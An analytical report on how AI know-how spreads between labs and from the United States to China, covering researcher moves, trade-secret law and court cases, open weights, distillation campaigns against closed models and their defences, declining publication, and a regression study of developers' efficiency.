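The most important departure so far was probably that of the group who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. At least six of the founders had co-written the GPT-3 paper, including Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, the first and last of its 31 listed authors. By December 2021 Anthropic had published research on a language model with 52 billion parameters. Meta, which had far more money and staff, released its replica of GPT-3 five months later, though Meta had started late and its model was over three times as large.

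Mistral was even quicker, releasing its first model about five months after it was founded in spring 2023. Its founders were Arthur Mensch, from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked on Meta's first Llama model. Mistral's model had 7 billion parameters and beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Mistral's own tests. The founders' experience must have helped a great deal, since a new company has no old code or experiments. But Meta had also published a lot about Llama, and it's hard to say how much the founders knew beyond what was published.

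In summer 2025 Meta tried to buy know-how on a larger scale. It set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired about a dozen researchers from OpenAI and others from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The OpenAI hires included Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, and Trapit Bansal, who had worked on reasoning models. According to Sam Altman, Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Because Meta already had plenty of chips, its hiring is an unusually good test of what new staff can add by themselves. In April 2026 Epoch AI still considered the result an open question.

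Staff also take know-how to the leaders. Epoch AI notes that some researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, which has much less compute, but that others move the opposite way, especially from universities to big companies. It doubts that followers can gain enough from copying, including through new staff, to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

### Moves from the United States to China

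A few senior people have gone from leading US labs to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead AI research after about 17 years at Google. Yao Shunyu worked on AI agents at OpenAI before going to Tencent, which named Yao its chief AI scientist in December 2025. People in such positions know many of a frontier lab's individual methods, as well as how it chooses its projects and divides up its compute.

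These moves attract attention partly because they are unusual. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, went back to a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and worked or studied at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

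Pay is one likely reason so many stayed. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after allowing for lower prices in China, the American labs pay about twice as much.

Even a low rate of return can matter a great deal, because one returnee can start a company. One of the ten, Zhilin Yang, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and was the lead author of XLNet, the model that RoBERTa narrowly beat in 2019. He founded Moonshot in 2023. Another founded a start-up, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

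The sample also misses younger researchers, who may never have gone to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang report that Chinese institutions' share of the researchers sampled at the conference rose from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2022, while the US share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. More researchers from China seem to be staying there from the start.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

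If Chinese labs relied on people returning from the United States, DeepSeek's staff lists should show it. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a database of research publications, to look up everyone credited on the company's first five papers. They updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026 to include DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4.

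| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of the authors with known careers had never worked or studied outside China. Of the 49 with US experience in the first study, 31 had spent only one year there. The people at the centre of the company were more likely to have spent time abroad. Half of the 28 authors with known affiliations who had contributed to all five papers had done so, eight of them in the United States.

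These figures are less precise than they look. The US institutions listed for DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital, a charity for infants and ORCID, an organisation that issues identity numbers to researchers. The database probably sometimes confused DeepSeek's staff with other people of the same name. Such mistakes would mostly credit staff with foreign experience they never had, so the home-grown share could be higher than 55 per cent. The author lists also include people who labelled data or worked on business and compliance, whose training is weak evidence of how DeepSeek learned its methods.

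Zegart and Johnston describe the researchers' return to China as a "one-way knowledge transfer" from the United States. But most of the US institutions on their list are universities, where much of the research is public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear, and Google appears once, as an author's current employer. This is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek did not get its methods by hiring people from the leading US labs, although a publication database can miss jobs that produced no papers.

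DeepSeek's staff may still have learned from American companies, because researchers can learn a US company's ways of working without leaving China. Daya Guo, one of the main contributors to R1, did a joint doctorate with Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. The study wrongly lists Guo as a former member of Microsoft Research in Britain.

### What the law lets employees take with them

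Many employers use non-compete clauses to stop staff from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce these clauses since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 it has also been illegal there to try to enforce one that an employee signed in another state. Some states let an employer block a move on the grounds that the new job would inevitably lead the person to use the old employer's secrets. California's courts reject that argument too, so a researcher can leave one lab and start at its main rival within days.

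British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable. Former employees of Google DeepMind told journalists in 2025 that the company used six-month clauses for some of its staff in Britain and year-long clauses for some senior researchers, who were paid while they waited. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, then after six months the best recipe these researchers remember would need about 1.7 times as much compute as the newest one, and after a year three times as much. Their general judgement would stay useful for much longer.

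Trade secret law applies in California too. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. An employee may not pass it on, even from memory. But employees may use their general skill and experience in a new job, and a competitor may discover the secret independently or work it out from a product.

Knowing how to diagnose an unstable training run is mostly skill, while the exact data mixture behind an unreleased model is probably a trade secret. Failed experiments are harder to classify, because California law can protect knowledge of what doesn't work. A former employer would struggle to prove a violation, though, since the only sign might be an experiment the new lab decided not to run.

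### xAI's cases against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI filed a trade secret lawsuit against Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, whom it accused of copying confidential files about its Grok chatbot before leaving for OpenAI. In September it filed another against OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken source code and other secrets to their new jobs there.

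Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) reported. The trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler said in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* that hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing its secrets. The company that sues has to show that its rival received and used the secrets.

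Lin dismissed the revised case for good on 15 June. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that Lin also held that asking new employees about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

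That last point matters most for the spread of ideas, because such conversations are an obvious way for a lab to learn what a rival has tried. The court ruled only that xAI's complaint gave too little reason to hold OpenAI responsible. The ruling leaves open whether any secrets reached OpenAI, and it did not decide the separate case against Li.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's TPU chips, GPU systems and custom network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and started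 another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence of such intent or knowledge, but upheld the others (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

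On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

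The Justice Department does not mention a working supercomputer built from the documents, so the case is weak evidence that stolen files helped a Chinese lab to catch up. Ding had to copy the documents because nobody could memorise them, and the copies gave prosecutors evidence. An engineer who left with one good idea about training would not have needed to copy anything, and so would not have left that kind of evidence.

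## What open weights and model outputs give away

A lab that can't hire a rival's researchers can still study what the rival releases. The weights of an open model show its design exactly, and a good technical report describes much of the training. A closed model's answers reveal little about how its developer built it, but a lab that trains on them can score close to the leader.

### What the weights show

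An open-weight release normally includes a short configuration file that gives the number of layers, the length of each token's vector, the number of experts and similar settings. People need these numbers to run the model, so they have to be right. Anyone can open Kimi K3's configuration file and see how many experts it has, whereas the leaked accounts of GPT-4 disagreed on whether it had 8 or 16.

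Researchers can also experiment on the weights. They can record which experts the router picks for different kinds of text, or remove a component to see whether the model gets worse.

Weights are the end product of training, and they don't include the training text, the learning rate, the reinforcement learning problems or any record of the runs that failed. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same architecture and started from the same base model, so their configuration files don't explain why R1 is better at mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that V3 solved 39.2 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and R1 solved 79.8 per cent.

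A few developers release nearly everything. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) recommends thinking of openness as a gradient and lists the reports on Pythia and the Olmo series as examples of fully open work. The developers of these models published the training data and code as well as the weights. None of the leading Chinese labs releases all three.

### What a technical report adds

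A report can supply much of what the weights leave out. DeepSeek's R1 paper gives the learning rate (3 × 10⁻⁶) and the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the last stage because higher values made the answers incoherent. To stop R1 from mixing languages, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, and reported that this made the model slightly worse at its tasks. A lab that knows these details can skip some experiments.

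*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses DeepSeek's report to reconstruct the path from GRPO, the company's reinforcement learning algorithm, to R1. It covers the problems that led to each change and two approaches that failed. The reconstruction has gaps where the report is unclear, such as whether the failures came before or after R1-Zero.

A Chinese lab published the fullest early account of how to train a strong reasoning model, and American companies can read it. Epoch AI points out that labs with a lot of compute can copy from those with less, especially when the smaller labs' models are open.

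### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the strict sense of the word, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives 90 per cent to Canberra, 8 to Sydney and 2 to Melbourne. If the student gives them 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the loss is 0.74. The minimum loss is 0.38, reached when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. From this one example, the student learns the right answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

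In the looser sense of distillation, now common in the industry, the student is trained only on text that the teacher generated. It learns that the next word was "Canberra" but would need many more samples to learn the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible word. This is ordinary fine-tuning on examples from another model.

Anyone with a model's weights can calculate the probability it gives each possible next token, so an open model allows distillation from both text and probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return text, with at most a few of the probabilities. Some forms of distillation are even harder for outsiders. Meta distilled some of its Llama 4 models from a much larger one while that model was still being trained, which requires control of both training runs.

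A student model can still learn a lot from text that includes the teacher's reasoning, because it can imitate the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to smaller models

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. It fine-tuned them on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of which involved reasoning, and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI describes this as distillation in the strict sense, but DeepSeek's paper describes training on generated text.

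| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The smallest student model beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored 16 points lower on the science questions. Ways of working through a problem seem to transfer to a small model more easily than knowledge does.

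DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0 per cent on AIME and 55.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, well below the distilled version. For a model of this size, learning from R1's outputs therefore worked better than repeating R1's training.

Copying also took very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 samples contain about 4 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly a five-thousandth of the estimated compute behind R1. This excludes the compute Alibaba had used to pretrain Qwen and the compute DeepSeek had used to train the teacher model.

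### How much compute distillation saves

According to Epoch AI, distilling R1 into Qwen cut the pretraining compute needed for a given mathematics score by a factor of a hundred or more. On GPQA Diamond, the saving was only several-fold. The saving for a model that is good at most things matters most to the compute race between labs, but there is little evidence on it.

Epoch AI's two other cases are Olmo 3 and OpenAI's "mini" models. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving. The mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do worse on some benchmarks, particularly tests of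 factual recall. Unlike a foreign competitor, OpenAI also has full access to the larger models.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed severalfold but not tenfold, which is roughly the gap between the leading labs and their poorer rivals. It calls this a weak guess, which seems fair because one of these cases measures tokens and the other measures parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute.

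### Why a distilled model flatters its maker

Even a several-fold saving in compute can substantially shrink the measured capability lag. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as RAND estimated, a fivefold saving is worth log 5 / log 15 = 0.59 years. A follower could therefore appear about seven months closer to the leader, as much as the average Chinese lag from 2023 to 2025, without having learned any of the leader's methods.

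DeepSeek's two experiments with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model show that benchmark scores can be a misleading guide to what a company knows how to do. If one company had fine-tuned the model on R1's text and another had built its own reinforcement learning system, the first would have scored 72.6 per cent on AIME and the second 47.0. Yet only the second would know how to train a model to reason without a teacher.

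The knowledge needed to run large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get from a model's outputs, because it doesn't appear in the text the finished model writes. A lab needs problems with reliable ways to check the answers, and software that can generate and grade thousands of attempts at a time. DeepSeek's system produced 8,192 answers in each round. The lab must also keep the training stable. DeepSeek found that one setting, which limits how much each update can change the model, discarded useful information if it was too low and could cause instability if it was too high.

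Nathan Lambert argues that a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many settings. Epoch AI agrees, and expects labs with less compute to need their own reinforcement learning even if they also distil. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its own results that distillation was economical and effective, but that going further might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

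A teacher model can help with parts of this work by writing practice problems or grading answers that no simple program can grade. The student's developer still has to build the system that uses those problems and grades.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating possible distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. A day later, Google reported disrupting a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

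In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
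| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through technical records, and said some of these pointed to individual DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

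The three cases should be judged separately because their volumes differ so much. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to teach the small Qwen and Llama models. At 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, which could help with particular skills but is not much for training a whole model. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, and it can't tell from its records how much of the text the companies trained on.

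Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it sells Claude and supports US export controls on chips. It argues that distillation makes these controls look less effective than they are, because people mistake copied abilities for Chinese innovation.

In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu to the list of accused companies and called distillation the core of the companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement".

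The advisory lists Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but all three came out after the first versions of V3 and R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may mean the updates. If so, the list does little to explain how DeepSeek first learned to build a reasoning model.

### The Chinese replies and the state of US policy

China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

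DeepSeek had already denied that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. It also said it had not deliberately added any model-written text to V3's pretraining data.

Chinese researchers train models on the outputs of American ones, and some have published papers about it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

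People disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view fits the history of methods better. DeepSeek could not have learned its compressed attention or its way of balancing experts from Claude's answers, and Western labs have since copied both methods. Distillation may still explain a large share of the gains in particular skills, such as coding.

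Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using model outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. US officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

By mid-October the US government had not put any company on its Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. The list restricts exports to the organisations it names. Congress was considering two measures. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models. A section of the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Defense Department and would also cover models substantially derived from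 Chinese ones. These measures would reduce the market for Chinese models but would not stop Chinese labs from collecting the outputs of American models.

### Hiding the reasoning

American labs have so far relied mostly on their own defences. OpenAI has hidden o1's full reasoning from users since the model launched. Anthropic gives software developers Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company has tightened the rules on how developers can reuse that reasoning, first for new accounts and then for all accounts on its newest models.

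*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the full reasoning therefore made copying less effective, but how much the summaries still helped depends on what the student could do before training.

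Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and, by its own account, given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. Some honest customers have had to change their software. Anthropic also warns that distillers can move to a less protected model, so its figures don't show how much American output still reaches Chinese labs in total.

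Some evidence suggests that the defences have slowed at least one follower. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One unnamed person attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and expected the new US limits on overseas computing to push the release into 2027. On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which has a new design built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. Zhipu says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

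## Whether reduced publishing has slowed the spread

The leading American labs had been publishing less about their methods for a year and a half when OpenAI began hiding its models' reasoning in September 2024. This decline in disclosure is easy to document, but it is much harder to tell whether other labs now learn new methods more slowly because of it.

### How the labs closed up

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, its number of layers and the make-up of its training text. The March 2023 GPT-4 report left out the model's size and the rest of its design, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

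Google changed its rules at about the same time. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff to hold back their own work, according to a Washington Post article that Slashdot (2023) quoted that May. ChatGPT had come out three months earlier.

A year later, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Anthropic said it still published all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the exception at the time. Daniel Zhang of Stanford University told Albergotti that the big companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to explain how their most advanced models worked. Counting papers would therefore miss much of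 the change.

The best-known restriction is Google DeepMind's. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers needed several approvals before they could publish (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the article). According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked other papers entirely, including some that revealed secrets about its Gemini models or made them look worse than a competitor's. It also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. One researcher called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some researchers left because of the rules.

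In reply, DeepMind acknowledged that the policy had changed. It said it still shared a lot of work with academics and was still committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), so there is little doubt that the rules exist. But nobody outside the company knows how many papers the rules have delayed or stopped.

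### What the transparency figures measure

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports that developers kept the training code private for 80 of 95 notable AI models released in 2025 and released it as open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models.

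The total of 95 is as of February 2026, and Stanford HAI's website gives higher counts for both the United States and China. The change since 2020 may partly reflect who builds notable models. Companies alone built 87 of the 95 and universities alone built one, and universities have more reason to release their code. Labs can also share a method without releasing the code. DeepSeek explained how it trained R1 in enough detail for others to repeat the work, but it didn't release its training code.

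A second measure is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of those contacted, 30 per cent agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

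The 17-point fall in the average exaggerates the change. The researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so nearly half of the fall comes from adding them.

The index is also a poor guide to the spread of methods, because many of its indicators cover topics such as copyright, usage data and accountability. DeepSeek scored 32 in the year it published the most useful public account of how to train a reasoning model. IBM scored 95, but none of the methods traced here came from IBM.

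### Comparing the delays for different ideas

If secrecy slowed the spread a great deal, followers should have taken longer to copy the ideas that leaders kept to themselves. The cases in earlier sections show no such pattern:

| Starting point | What the leader made public | Delay before others had it working | What it cost to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | Paper and code | 12 months (OpenAI's GPT) | Days on a few machines |
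| BERT, October 2018 | Paper, code and weights | 5 months (Baidu's ERNIE) | Days, or less with Google's weights |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper | 7 months (DeepMind's Gopher), 23 months (Meta's OPT-175B) | Millions of dollars |
| Switch Transformer, January 2021 | Paper | 5 months (Wu Dao 2.0), nearly 3 years (Mixtral) | A full pretraining run |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Scores, two plots and some examples | 2 months (R1-Lite-Preview), 4 months (DeepSeek-R1) | About $300,000, given a strong base model |

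In these figures, the most secret idea spread fastest. This is only weak evidence that secrecy doesn't slow the spread of ideas, because the cases differ in too many other ways.

The cases differ in cost, as the last column shows, and in when they happened. When Google published BERT, language models were mainly a research subject. By the time OpenAI announced o1, ChatGPT had made them a large business, and several companies had strong base models and money to spend on catching up.

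There were also more rivals by 2024, which can shorten the wait for the first follower even if secrecy slows each lab. In the earlier model of independent discovery, four rivals who each needed 24 months on average had their first success after an average of 6 months. If secrecy doubled each rival's time to 48 months but there were twelve rivals, the first success would come after an average of 48/12 = 4 months. Judged only by the first follower, ideas would seem to spread faster, although each lab took twice as long. These numbers are invented, but the table of delays could mislead in the same way because it mostly records first successes.

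Another problem is that the table includes only ideas that got out. If a lab found a useful training method in 2023 and no rival has learned of it, the method can't appear in any list of delays. The table therefore omits the longest-lasting secrets, and there is no way to know how many there are.

The lag also depends on the starting date. Counted from the first reports about Q\*, DeepSeek-R1 came 14 months after OpenAI's work instead of four. The new secrecy doesn't necessarily explain the extra ten months, since OpenAI also waited about seven months after training GPT-3 before it published the paper. The bigger change was that in 2024 other labs had to work out OpenAI's method for themselves, whereas in 2020 they could read how it had built the model once the paper was out.

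A fairer test would follow one idea before and after publication. The history of reasoning models comes close to such a test. DeepSeek's published method seems to have helped small groups more than it helped OpenAI's main competitors.

### Capability lags before and after 2023

The capability lag doesn't show a clear slowdown either. The best-documented case before 2023 is GPT-3, which DeepMind surpassed after 7 months, or 14 months counting from when OpenAI finished training it. From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models were on average 7 months behind American ones. That lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, while Chinese labs were still catching up with GPT-4. It then fell, even though American labs had not become more open.

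This comparison is rough because Epoch AI's lag series begins in 2023 and there is no equivalent for earlier years. DeepMind was a rich lab with Google's chips, so its delay in 2020 is not a good baseline for Chinese companies in 2024. Distillation could also hide a slowdown. If secrecy had added several months to the method lag while distillation took several months off the capability lag, the published figures would look much as they do now.

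The wider gap that Huxiu reported in December 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because secrecy was only one possible cause. By then Chinese labs also faced tighter limits on overseas computing and stronger defences against distillation.

### A statistical search for "secret sauce"

Dates alone can't separate a lab's methods from its compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to do this with a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure was MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. They fitted this equation:

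ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute, calculated as 6ND. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, so going from 90 to 95 per cent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. The term δ is the same for every model from a given period and represents progress that all developers share. The term ν is the same for every model from one developer and represents that developer's own advantage, or "secret sauce". The term ε is whatever remains unexplained about a particular model.

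A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.789, and moving from the first period (up to September 2023) to the last (from July 2024) raised them by 0.692. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

The same conversion gives each developer's efficiency relative to small developers:

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
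|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60 times | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 times | Yes |
| xAI | 13 times | No |
| OpenAI | 10 times | No |
| Anthropic | 9 times | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 times | Yes |
| Google | 6 times | Yes |
| Meta | 5 times | No |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times | No |

Developer effects explained about 14 per cent of the differences in scores across all the models, and compute explained 32 per cent. Nearly half of the variation was specific to individual models. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

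At the frontier, compute mattered much more. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30 to 85 per cent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute rose by a factor of about 5,000. Compute contributed 2.9 to the gain, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own advantage 0.3, while GPT-4.5's unexplained inefficiency subtracted 1.3. They conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

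At lower levels of performance, methods made a large difference. The compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold among the main developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

If compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance, keeping methods secret can have little effect on who leads. But Mertens and colleagues overcount the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. They put it at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the result of 6ND with all 671 billion parameters. Each token uses only 37 billion of them, so the real figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. They therefore count the compute saved by mixture-of-experts, one of the most important methods of the period, as if it had been used.

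This changes the result a good deal in at least one case. From Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, the log-odds rose by about 1.8, and the study attributes 1.5 of that to compute. With the lower figure and the same coefficient, compute contributes only about 0.5. A full correction would require refitting the equation, but it would probably attribute much more of the rise to better methods. The same mistake may be why DeepSeek comes last in the table of developers.

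The figure for GPT-4.5 is doubtful too. Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 200 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. For large closed models they had to rely on guesses from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and most of GPT-4.5's strange inefficiency would disappear. When they excluded the website's estimates, compute was still the largest factor, but the top model was then DeepSeek-V3, whose compute is overstated.

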